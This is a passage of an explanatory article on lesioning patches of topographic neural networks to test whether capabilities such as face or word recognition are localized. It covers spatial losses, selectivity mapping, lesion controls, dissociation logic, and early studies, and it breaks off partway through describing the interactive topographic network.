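# Lesioning patches of topographic neural networks to test whether capabilities are localized

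## What is a topographic network, and how is a patch of it lesioned?

A topographic neural network is an artificial neural network whose units have fixed positions on a two-dimensional sheet and form a map after training, in which neighbouring units respond similarly. In a vision network, one region of the sheet may respond strongly to faces and another to scenes. In a language model, regions may respond more strongly to verbs or nouns. Neuroscientists build these networks mostly to model the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which contains many similar maps.

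Lesioning such a network means disabling some of its units, typically a whole patch of the map, and then measuring what the network can no longer do. The method comes from neurology, where patients with local brain damage gave early evidence about what different parts of the brain do. Damage from a stroke is imprecise and can't be undone, but in a network the experimenter can choose exactly which units to disable, measure the effect, restore them and repeat the test elsewhere. The aim is to find out whether a capability is confined to the patch that responds to it or only concentrated there.

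### Units, layers and the sheet

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The first layer receives the pixels of an image or the words of a text, each later layer receives the activations of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are.

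In an ordinary network, the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, apart from the spatial layout that image models inherit from the picture. Swapping unit 12 with unit 700, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Adjacent units in such a layer therefore don't form a meaningful patch.

In a topographic network, every unit has a fixed position on a grid called a sheet. *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) typically used 32-by-32 grids, or 1,024 units per layer. The language model in *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) has 28-by-28 grids. Most designs give each layer its own sheet, but *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni,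 a model of images, sound and text that joins all of its layers into one large sheet.

The idea of a topographic network comes from the cortex. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) review the main facts about vision in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*. In the first visual area, neurons that prefer edges of a similar tilt lie side by side, and the preferred tilt rotates smoothly around points called pinwheels. Later in the visual pathway, neurons that respond more to faces, places, limbs or written words gather in patches, and the size and number of these patches are fairly consistent from person to person. A popular explanation is that wiring takes up space and energy, so a brain that keeps neurons that work together close to each other can be smaller and use less energy. Other causes probably contribute, including developmental gradients and the statistics of the input,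 which AlKhamissi and colleagues mention. But wiring is the explanation that people have turned into training methods.

### Training a map into a network

The most common recipe adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, such as the error in naming objects or predicting the next word. The spatial loss is a penalty that falls as the sheet becomes more orderly, and α sets its weight. When α is zero, the network is an ordinary one, and Margalit and colleagues found no map in it. They found well-formed maps at intermediate values and deteriorating maps at high ones. At the setting they chose, the median accuracy in sorting images into object categories was 43.9 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the same network without the spatial loss. Anyone who lesions a topographic network therefore has to measure the damage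 against that network's own intact score.

Methods differ in what the spatial loss measures. The most literal choice is the wiring itself. For a connection of weight W between two units a distance D apart, Blauch and colleagues charge the squared distance times W²/(1 + W²), and add this up over all connections:

wiring cost = Σ D² · W² / (1 + W²)

Doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty. The weight term rises from 0 towards 1 and levels off as the weight grows. A weight of 0.1 gives about 0.01, a weight of 1 gives 0.5 and a weight of 3 gives 0.9. Strengthening an already strong connection adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the network reduces the penalty mainly by having few long connections. *Beyond topography* (2025) traces this approach to Jacobs and Jordan, who penalized long connections in small networks in 1992.

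Blauch and colleagues found that pressure towards short connections alone produced little topography until they added restrictions borrowed from biology. The most powerful restriction was that connections from one layer to the next could excite but not inhibit. They call the resulting model an interactive topographic network.

The correlation loss takes a detour around the wiring. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, reasoned that the more alike two neurons respond, the closer together they should sit if wiring is to stay short. Similarity of response can then stand in for wiring cost, and it is easy to compute. Show the network a batch of inputs. For every pair of units, calculate the correlation between their activations across the batch, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they have nothing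 to do with each other. Call this list r. For the same pairs write down the inverse distances, usually 1/(1 + distance), so that close pairs get high values. Call this list d. In the form that Rathi and colleagues use, the loss is

spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where corr is again the ordinary correlation coefficient. The loss is 0 when similarity tracks closeness perfectly and 1 when it does the exact opposite. Margalit and colleagues use the same expression without the ½, which only rescales it.

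A line of four units can illustrate how this works. Suppose two units respond to faces and two to scenes. Of the six possible pairs, the face pair and the scene pair each have a correlation of 0.8, and the four mixed pairs have a correlation of 0.

| Positions | Inverse distance d | r in the order face, face, scene, scene | r in the order face, scene, face, scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 |
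| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| corr(r, d) | | 0.68 | −0.49 |
| Spatial loss | | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The smooth order scores far better, but it doesn't reach zero because the two units in the middle are neighbours with nothing in common. Any border between two clusters has this effect. During training, the units' positions stay fixed, and the weights change until the units at those positions respond in a more orderly way.

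Two details of this loss matter for lesions. First, it compares patterns, so it does not require any particular level of correlation. Margalit and colleagues also tried a version in which each correlation had to equal the inverse distance, and found that only pathologically high correlations could satisfy it where units lie close together. Second, the loss is local. A 28 by 28 sheet has 306,936 pairs of units, too many to handle at every step, so Rathi and colleagues sample five small neighbourhoods per layer, each reaching five units out from its centre. Such a loss does not force all the face units into one place, so a category can end up with several separate patches, and a lesion to one leaves the others intact.

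It is also possible to ignore activations and smooth the weights. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arrange a layer so that each position on the sheet holds the full list of weights coming into one unit. They then make a blurred copy of the sheet by shrinking it threefold in each direction and stretching it back to full size, which wipes out fine detail. The loss is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the two:

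spatial loss = −(1/N) Σ (C · C′) / (‖C‖ ‖C′‖)

Here C and C′ are matching lists of weights from the sheet and its blurred copy, N is the number of lists, and the cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Blurring hardly changes a sheet that is already smooth, so its loss is close to −1, the minimum. A scattered sheet loses most of its structure when blurred, so its loss is near 0. Since units in the same layer receive the same inputs, neighbouring units with similar weights also respond similarly, which produces a map in the activations as well as in the weights. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) describes a more direct variant that penalizes the average cosine distance between the weights of neighbouring units.

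In their language models, Deb and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first layer of each feed-forward module, the part that processes each word position separately. The other parts of the model have no map, and a lesion to the sheet leaves those parts intact.

A fourth route needs no spatial loss. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds the geometry into the connections of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In a transformer, a step called attention compares each word with the others using two sets of numbers, queries and keys. *Topoformer* lays both sets out on grids and lets each key interact only with a local pool of queries. It also replaces the fully connected layer at the end of the attention step with one whose units connect only to a small surrounding area. Neighbouring units then share most of their inputs and come to respond similarly.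 One can also rearrange the units of a trained network into a topographic map, but as Deb and colleagues point out, this leaves the representations unchanged, so the network still computes the same thing.

### Finding the patches

A trained sheet has no labels, so researchers find a face patch with a localizer, a tool from brain imaging that uses contrasting inputs to bring out one kind of response. Margalit and colleagues used 1,440 grayscale pictures in five categories: faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. For language, Rathi and colleagues used 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, each twelve words long, so the two sets differ in meaning and grammar but not in length.

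Next comes a score for every unit. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to the others, and a common measure of it is the t-value:

t = (mean response to the category − mean response to the rest) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

The σ² terms are the variances of the two sets of responses, and the N terms are the numbers of inputs in each set. A large positive t means that the unit reliably prefers the category. Blauch and colleagues convert t into −s·log(p), where p is the test's p-value and s is the sign of t, so that strong preferences in either direction get scores of large magnitude. Colouring each position on the sheet by its unit's score gives a selectivity map. A reliable preference can still be small, because with enough pictures, a unit that responds only slightly more to faces than to houses will get a large t.

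How clustered is the map? The eye is a poor judge, so Rathi and colleagues use Moran's I, a measure from geography:

I = (N/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

In this formula, x is the selectivity of a unit, x̄ is the average over all N units, wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the w's. On a grid, units are neighbours if they share an edge or a corner. The sum in the numerator multiplies each unit's deviation from the average by its neighbour's. If units with high selectivity sit next to each other, and so do units with low selectivity, the products are positive and I rises towards 1. If selectivity is scattered at random, the products cancel and I is near 0. If high and low alternate, I is negative. For the four units on a line, with selectivities of +1 for the face units and −1 for the scene units, the smooth order gives I =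 0.33 and the alternating order gives I = −1. The smooth order cannot get near 1 on a strip this short, because one of the three neighbouring pairs joins a face unit to a scene unit.

In the language model of Rathi and colleagues, the map of verbs against nouns has a Moran's I of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model trained without the spatial loss. Human cortex, measured with functional MRI, has 0.96, partly because a scanner averages over many neurons per measurement. When Rathi and colleagues blurred their model's activations to imitate the scanner, its score rose to 0.81. Blurring also raised the score of the model without the spatial loss, to 0.60, so values of Moran's I can be compared only between maps with similar blurring.

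A high Moran's I does not prove that there is anything to lesion either, because a map can be smooth even when few of its units are selective. Rathi and colleagues ran the same verb and noun test on a Topoformer and got a Moran's I of 0.66, higher than their own model's, although only about a tenth of the Topoformer's units were significantly selective for verbs or nouns.

### Disabling a patch

A selectivity map shows which units respond to faces, but a unit can respond to faces without anything downstream using its output. Finding out which units the network relies on to recognize faces requires interfering with them, for example by lesioning them.

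A focal lesion is the type of lesion most like a small stroke. To make one, Blauch and colleagues smooth the selectivity map for a category, find its peak, and draw a circle around the peak large enough to contain a chosen fraction of the layer's units. A 20 percent lesion in a layer of 1,024 units covers about 205 of them. The researchers hold the activations of these units at zero at every time step, so the units pass nothing on. Then, without retraining the network, they test it on faces, objects and scenes separately and compare each score with the score before the damage.

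A circular lesion also disables other units that sit among the face units, and it misses face units outside the circle. A selectivity-ordered lesion avoids both problems by ranking all the units in the layer by their selectivity for faces and disabling the top 20 percent, wherever they are. If the face region is round and smooth, the two procedures pick nearly the same units and should do nearly the same damage. If the region is ragged or in several pieces, the ranking picks the more relevant set. The ranking doesn't use the units' positions, so it also works on networks without a map and is the natural way to compare the two kinds of network.

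Any large enough lesion will impair a network somewhat, so researchers need to compare it with a random lesion of the same size. Random lesions come in two forms. Blauch and colleagues describe circles centred on randomly chosen units, which keep the shape of the damage and change only its location. The alternative is to disable the same number of units scattered across the whole sheet. The choice matters because neighbouring units in a topographic network carry similar information. A scattered lesion removes a few units from every cluster and leaves many similar ones to compensate, while a circle of the same size can remove a whole cluster. If a focal lesion does more damage than a scattered one, that may only show that losing a whole neighbourhood is harmful. Showing that a particular neighbourhood matters for faces requires a comparison with circles elsewhere on the sheet.

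Setting activations to zero is blunt. It removes everything a unit contributes, including whatever it does for other categories. Suppression is a gentler method, and AlKhamissi and colleagues use it on Topo-Omni. They first compute a direction for the category:

v = average activations on faces − average activations on everything else

The direction v is a list with one number per chosen unit. While the network runs, the intervention adds λ·v to the activations of those units. A negative λ pushes the units away from their typical response to faces. Suppose two units average 5 and 3 on faces, and 1 and 2 on everything else. The direction is the difference, (4, 1). If a face would normally produce activations of 4 and 3, setting λ = −1 changes them to 0 and 2. The second unit keeps most of its activity because it responds only slightly more to faces than to everything else.

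Suppression also subtracts the same amount from a unit's activation whatever the input. A picture of a chair that would have produced 1 and 2 now produces −3 and 1, and the later layers may never have received a value like −3 in training. AlKhamissi and colleagues also choose their targets by rank, taking the top 10 percent of the selective units in a region. Their experiment is therefore closer to a selectivity-ordered lesion than to a focal one, even though the units mostly lie together on the sheet.

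All of these methods test whether the lesioned units are necessary for a capability. If the network recognizes faces as well as before without them, either they were not necessary for face recognition or other units can do the same job. If recognition fails, the units were necessary for it, but they may also be necessary for other capabilities.

To test sufficiency, AlKhamissi and colleagues do the opposite. In what they call driving, they use a positive λ to push the units towards their typical response to faces, then check whether the network answers "face" whatever the picture shows. A positive result shows that activity in those units is enough to produce that answer. It does not show that the units could tell one face from another on their own, which is a much harder task and is what most people mean by face recognition.

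Units can also be driven according to their position on the sheet. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) simulate an electrode at one point on the sheet. The added activity is greatest at the electrode and fades exponentially with distance, over a range that grows with the current. It reaches every unit in range, regardless of selectivity. Only a network with a sheet allows this experiment, because the stimulation depends on each unit's distance from the electrode.

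Activation patching can test for either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of copying. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, such as a photograph of a face and one of a house, and saves the activations from both runs. To test sufficiency, they run the network on the house again, but replace the chosen units' activations with those from the face. If the answer changes to "face", those activations were sufficient to change it. To test necessity, they run the network on the face, replace the chosen units' activations with those from the house, and check whether the network still recognizes the face. An advantage over zeroing is that each unit receives a value it really produces for some input. Unusual individual values therefore can't explain a failure, although the combination of house activations in one patch and face activations everywhere else may never have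 occurred before.

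## What pattern of damage would show that a capability is localized?

Suppose a researcher disables the face patch of a vision network, and the network's score on faces falls by 40 points. Before concluding that face recognition is localized in that patch, the researcher needs to test other capabilities and lesion other parts of the network. If scene recognition also falls by 40 points, the patch isn't specific to faces. If lesions elsewhere hurt face recognition just as much, the capability isn't confined to the patch. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023), a review of lesion research in neurology, makes the second point about patients: when a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, it shows that damage to X is enough to impair Y, but damage to something else may be enough too.

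### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when brain damage leaves a patient much better at one task than at another. Two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives an example from reading. One patient could read all regular words and all made-up words, but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The traditional explanation is that the brain has separate modules, each serving one function. One looks up whole words, another applies spelling rules, and each patient has lost a different one.

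A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because one of the tasks may be more fragile. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 units between its input and output on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, which did not. Removing connections at random made the network fail on the irregular items first, although no part of it was dedicated to them. The network also withstood more damage before failing on items that had appeared more often in training. Similarly, a lesioned vision network could lose the ability to recognize faces before objects because the face test is harder or because the training pictures included fewer faces.

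A double dissociation, in which one lesion hurts faces more and another hurts scenes more, rules out the explanation that faces are merely more fragile, because then every lesion should hurt faces more. But the lesions have to be the same size. If face recognition declines steadily as damage increases, while scene recognition holds up until half the units are gone and then collapses, a small lesion anywhere will hurt faces more and a large lesion anywhere will hurt scenes more, even if both capabilities use the same units. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Bullinaria produced a similar effect in a fully distributed network by making irregular items about 30 times as frequent in training as regular ones. The network lost mostly regular items after light damage and mostly irregular ones after heavy damage.

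### Predictions for modular, graded and distributed systems

Plotting each capability's deficit against lesion size is more informative than comparing a single pair of lesions. The researcher starts with a small lesion at the centre of the target capability's region, enlarges it step by step, and tests every capability at each size. Lesions of a single size, such as the 20 percent lesions in the interactive topographic network, give only one point on each curve.

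In a strictly modular system, the target capability's deficit increases as a lesion in its module grows, until the capability is gone. Other capabilities are impaired only once the lesion crosses the module's border, so their deficit curves are flat at first and then rise. Lesions outside the module leave the target intact.

In a graded system, units matter less to the target capability the farther they are from its centre. Other capabilities have their own centres, and the regions overlap. All the deficit curves therefore start to rise early and have no sharp bend, but the target's rises fastest. If the researcher moves a lesion of fixed size across the sheet, the deficits change gradually.

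In a fully distributed system, every unit contributes about equally to every capability, so the position of a lesion makes no difference. Disabling any 20 percent of the units removes about 20 percent of what each capability depends on. The damage curves for different capabilities can still differ, but only because some capabilities are more fragile than others.

A double dissociation from lesions of equal size is good evidence against a fully distributed system, but it doesn't show whether the system is modular or graded. Bullinaria illustrates this with an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Damage to two different places in the visual cortex affects two different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, but the map of the visual field is continuous and has no natural division into modules. The sheet of a topographic network is also a continuous map, so we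 should expect double dissociations there whether or not it contains modules.

### A worked example

Take two capabilities, a target and a neighbour, on a line of units. For each capability, the importance of the units follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a total of 1. The target's curve has its centre at 0 and the neighbour's has its centre at d. A lesion disables every unit within a distance r of the target's centre. If the deficit is simply the share of importance that the lesion removes, then

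target deficit = Φ(r) − Φ(−r)

neighbour deficit = Φ(r − d) − Φ(−r − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x.

| Lesion reaches | Target deficit | Neighbour deficit, centres 2 apart | Neighbour deficit, centres 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 either side | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 either side | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 either side | 99.7% | 84% | 16% |

With the centres 4 apart, a lesion that reaches 2 either side removes nearly all of the target and almost none of the neighbour. Most people would call that a selective deficit. With the centres 2 apart, the same lesion removes half of the neighbour, which is a graded deficit. The importance curves have the same smooth shape in both cases. The outcome depends on the distance between the centres relative to the width of the curves. A spatial loss sets neither of these, because it only rewards neighbouring units for responding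 alike, which they can do in both arrangements. A smooth map can therefore give either result, and a high Moran's I doesn't predict which.

The example also contains a double dissociation, even though there is no border anywhere on the line. With the centres 2 apart, a lesion reaching 1 either side of the neighbour's centre removes 68 percent of the neighbour and 16 percent of the target, the reverse of the first row.

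A better-shaped lesion can reduce the collateral damage. The best strategy is to start with the units that matter most to the target relative to how much they matter to the neighbour. On this line, that means starting at the far left and working towards the neighbour. When the centres are 2 apart, removing 95 percent of the target this way still removes 36 percent of the neighbour, compared with 50 percent for the centred lesion. When the centres are 4 apart, it removes about 1 percent. So most of the collateral damage in the closer arrangement comes from the overlap itself rather than the lesion's shape.

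A real sheet has two dimensions, so a lesion must have a larger radius to remove the same share of a capability as it would in one dimension. If the capability has a round Gaussian profile, a circular lesion with a radius of 1 standard deviation removes 39 percent of it, and a radius of 2 standard deviations removes 86 percent.

A more serious complication is that researchers can see only selectivity before they make a lesion, not the importance curves. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews several studies of artificial networks in which the selectivity of single units was a poor guide to performance, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. If selectivity and importance peak in different places, a lesion centred on the peak of selectivity will be off-centre for importance. Suppose the importance curves of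 two capabilities are centred 2 apart, and a lesion reaching 1 either side lands midway between them. It removes 48 percent of each capability, so the dissociation disappears.

### Thresholds and redundancy

The example assumes that performance falls in proportion to the importance lost. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, write the relation more generally:

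Y = Ω(M ∘ X)

M is the map of the units or brain areas that a function depends on, X is the map of the lesion, and M ∘ X is their overlap. Ω is the rule that turns that overlap into the deficit Y. In the worked example, Ω adds up the lost importance, but real networks may follow quite different rules.

Damage may have no visible effect until it passes a threshold. A network that names objects gives the answer with the highest score, so its answer stays right until a wrong one scores higher. Suppose that each capability works perfectly until it has lost 60 percent of what it depends on, and then fails completely. If the centres of two capabilities are 2 apart, a lesion that reaches 2 either side of the target's centre abolishes the target and leaves the neighbour's performance unchanged. The target then looks like a perfect module, even though the neighbour has lost half of what it depends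 on. With a threshold of 10 percent, even a lesion reaching 1 either side abolishes both capabilities, although it removes four times as much of the target as of the neighbour. Testing many lesion sizes helps, because a threshold shows up as a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop in performance.

Redundancy also changes the shape of the curves. Suppose that two units, drawn independently from the importance curve, can each handle a given face, so that the network fails on that face only if it loses both. The deficit is then the square of the share removed, so a loss of 68 percent produces a deficit of 47 percent, while a loss of 16 percent produces a deficit of only 2 percent. If the neighbour has the same redundancy, the lesion looks far more selective than it would without redundancy.

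Redundancy between patches is harder to detect. If a network has two face patches and either is sufficient alone, lesioning one produces no deficit, and a researcher who tests patches one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Pombo and colleagues simulated a related problem in stroke research, with three critical areas on a 42-by-42-pixel grid. In the difficult version, a deficit appeared only if a lesion hit area A together with area B or area C, and the orientation of the lesions varied with their location. A standard test at each pixel then identified a highly significant region very different from the true one. In a network, researchers choose the lesions and can avoid misleading patterns of damage, but they still have to lesion patches together to find out whether one can replace another.

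### Do undamaged parts carry on as before?

Some neuropsychologists have criticized the inference from damage to function. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) challenged the "locality assumption" that undamaged parts of the mind go on working as they did before. If this assumption is false, a deficit may reflect disruption in healthy areas as well as the loss of the damaged one. Farah argued that dropping it led to more plausible conclusions about the normal mind in three cases: selective problems with knowledge of living things, with shifting visual attention and with conscious face recognition. She still used lesion evidence, but proposed interpreting it on the assumption that processing is graded, distributed and interactive.

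Other researchers disputed how much follows from this. Plaut (1994) replied that parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption. Another commentary, *local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), accepted the criticism of the assumption but denied that this commits anyone to distributed representations.

In an artificial network, locality holds in the sense that every surviving unit keeps its weights and applies the same rule to its inputs, since the researchers don't retrain the network. But the inputs themselves change. Suppose a later unit that helps to recognize animals receives an input of 3 from the face patch and 2 from a body patch, and needs a total of at least 4 to respond. A lesion of the face patch silences this unit, so the network gets worse at recognizing animals even though the unit is intact. The disturbance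 can spread further in networks with recurrent connections, which carry activity back to earlier units or sideways within a layer. The effect of a lesion therefore reflects how much the rest of the network relies on the patch, not only what the patch does by itself. Researchers can measure how far the disturbance spreads by recording the surviving units before and after the lesion.

### Double dissociation without modules

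A year later, Plaut published an analysis of a double dissociation in a network with no module for either capability. The network came from Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, and it pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria describes it as having 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and as having learned 40 words. It also had "clean-up" units, which fed back into the meaning units and helped the network settle on the right meaning. Damaging the connections from the letter units to the next layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while damaging the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

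The network used both the direct connections from the letters and the clean-up units for abstract and concrete words, but to different degrees. Concrete words had more active features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections. Traditional reasoning would wrongly infer a separate module for each kind of word.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the lesions revealed this correctly. That seems right, but it is still hard to name a site after the capability it supports. A supposed face patch might be a patch for telling very similar shapes apart, which the network needs more for faces than for chairs or tables. Disabling it would still produce a selective face deficit. To check, a researcher could test whether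 the network, with the patch disabled, also gets worse at telling similar-looking cars or birds apart, as it should if the patch has this more general role.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, each time checking whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and in some cases only one game.

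The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic, that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to current methods for interpreting AI, including activation patching.

Jonas and Kording attribute part of the problem to their tests. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and they suggest they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Recognizing a face also takes many steps, most of which a network needs for other objects too, so the choice of comparison tasks matters a great deal. Jonas and Kording accept that a larger lesion, such as removing the whole graphics chip, might separate functions roughly, although they wouldn't call that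 understanding. A patch of a topographic network is more like the graphics chip than a single transistor. Lindsay adds that artificial networks are a better test case than a microprocessor because they share more basic properties with brains, and because researchers can check an explanation by making predictions and running new experiments.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, think the main problem is making one lesion at a time. They lesioned every part of a very small network that played Space Invaders and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing one neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, made little difference, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. They then disabled many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, which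 is its average contribution across those combinations. The neuron that had seemed unimportant had the highest value.

Lesioning in combination is more practical with patches than with single units. The number of combinations doubles with every element, so a layer of 1,024 units has far too many to test. If the researcher divides the sheet into 16 patches, there are only 120 pairs and 65,536 combinations in all.

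Even a perfect set of lesions would not explain how a network works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes a hypothetical neuropsychologist who takes a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out those with faulty displays, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Testing whether a capability is localized in a topographic network is about as limited a goal as finding which part the display needs, and lesions are suited to it.

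### The controls a sound test needs

A convincing lesion experiment needs six comparisons or precautions:

1. Random patches of the same size. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that these were just the extreme ends of a bell curve of lesion effects. Researchers therefore need to know the whole curve. If the face patch produces a more selective deficit than all of 99 random patches, chance alone would put it first only about one time in 100.

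2. Patches at other chosen sites, such as the peaks for scenes and objects. These lesions test for a double dissociation. Lesioning two patches together also shows whether one was compensating for the other.

3. Scattered lesions with the same number of units. If they do as much selective damage as the face patch, the position of the units doesn't matter.

4. The same test on a network without a map. It should have the same architecture and training data but no spatial loss, and both networks should get a selectivity-ordered lesion. If both networks show equally selective deficits, the map has gathered the important units together but has not made the capability more separable.

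5. Tasks of matched difficulty. The intact network should score about the same on both, and random lesions should harm both about equally. Chance levels matter too. A fall from 90 to 60 percent wipes out three quarters of the above-chance score if guessing gives 50 percent, but only a third if guessing gives 1 percent.

6. Separate data for choosing the site and for measuring the deficit. Suppose that 100 patches have no real effect, and each measured deficit has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worst-looking patch will show a deficit of about 7.5 points on average. Testing that patch again on new images removes the illusion, and the same precaution applies to choosing the size of the lesion.

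## What happened when patches of topographic vision networks were lesioned?

In both a small network from 2011 and a much larger one from 2022, lesioning a patch impaired performance most on the category that the patch preferred, but also somewhat on the other categories. These deficits are graded, like those in the Gaussian example when the two centres are close together. Lesions in All-TNN, a network published in 2025, instead tested how many units a smooth map can lose without performing worse.

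### Early networks with a bias towards short connections

Work on such networks began with Jacobs and Jordan (1992), who asked in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* whether some of the adult brain's modular organization could develop through learning. They found that networks with a bias towards short connections tend to break a problem into separate tasks. According to Blauch and colleagues, the network learned to report both what an object was and where it was, and information about the two tasks became spatially organized. The penalty on a connection rose with the tenth power of its length, so doubling the length multiplied the penalty by 1,024.

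A division like this should make a network vulnerable to selective damage, because a lesion near one set of output units would mostly hit the units that serve those outputs. But Jacobs and Jordan had placed the outputs for "what" and "where" in different locations, so their network didn't have to find a division among categories that all lead to the same kind of answer, as faces, objects and scenes do.

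Plaut (2002), in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*, used a similar bias to model optic aphasia, a disorder in which patients can't name objects they see, although they can show by gestures that they recognize them and can name them by touch. One explanation is that the brain stores visual meanings separately from other meanings, and that the damage cuts the visual store off from speech. Plaut's network instead had a single system for meaning, and its topographic bias let different parts of that system specialize to different degrees. On this account, damage can produce the disorder even if there is no separate visual store.

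Naming is also fragile because things that look alike rarely have names that sound alike, so a damaged network can't use visual similarity to find the right name. A naming deficit can therefore reflect both the site of the lesion and the difficulty of the task.

In *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, Plaut and Behrmann (2011) lesioned a network that recognized visual categories. Its inputs were 32-by-32-pixel line drawings of 34 faces, 40 three-letter words and 9 houses, each at nine scales. The faces and words differed only near the centre, the faces in small details such as the distance between the eyes. The houses differed in features across the whole picture, such as porches and windows.

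Two groups of 64 units each, representing the left and right hemispheres, received the drawings as input. Each group formed a strip 32 columns long and two units wide, with central vision at one end and the edge of the visual field at the other. Plaut and Behrmann made connections from the picture to a strip learn more slowly the more columns they spanned, rather than using a spatial loss. With their Gaussian curve, a connection spanning three columns learned at about 61 percent of the full rate, and one spanning nine columns at about 1 percent.

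Both hemispheres connected to the same 83 output units, one for each face, word and house. The only built-in difference between the hemispheres was that the left one also connected to 40 language units, which had to identify the words.

After training, the network identified every drawing correctly. Plaut and Behrmann then removed three neighbouring columns (6 of the 64 units in one hemisphere) and tested the network on all 747 pictures. They repeated this at different positions along each strip.

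| Position of the lesion | Largest deficit | Milder deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Left hemisphere, near central vision | Words | Faces |
| Right hemisphere, near central vision | Faces | Words |
| Right hemisphere, towards the edge of vision | Houses | Faces |

Lesions of equal size thus produced a double dissociation between words and faces, though the network had scored perfectly on both before the damage. Fragility can't explain the house deficit either. Houses were the easiest category to learn because there were only 9 to tell apart, yet a lesion towards the edge of vision hurt them most.

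Words and faces overlapped because both depend on fine detail at the centre of the picture, and so both relied on units at the central end of the strips. The language units pulled words towards the left, making more room for faces on the right, but nothing in the training forced the two apart completely. The same general pattern appeared with different starting weights, learning settings and numbers of units. However, the network learned only 83 schematic drawings, and Plaut and Behrmann had chosen drawings and connections to pull the categories together in some ways and apart in others.

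### The interactive topographic network

In 2022, Blauch and colleagues ran the first large test of the approach on natural images. Their interactive topographic network starts with an encoder, the standard 50-layer image network ResNet-50. They trained the encoder on equal numbers of pictures of faces, objects and scenes, then froze its weights. The encoder feeds a chain of three areas modelled on inferotemporal cortex, the part of the primate brain that helps recognize faces and objects.

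Each area is a 32-by-32 grid with an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit at every position. Units connect to others in the same area, but only the excitatory units send signals to the next area. The wiring cost applies within and between areas. The encoder has no topographic map, and it extracts features that help to tell faces, objects and scenes apart before a picture reaches the first area. The lesions could therefore test only whether the last stages of recognition are localized.

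The three areas learned 300 categories, 100 each for faces, objects and scenes, with 500 training pictures per category. Each face category was a different person, so face recognition here means telling people apart, not just detecting a face. The intact network correctly classified 86.4 percent of new pictures of faces, 81.8 percent of objects and 65.9 percent of scenes. Random guessing among the 300 categories would be right 0.3 percent of the time.

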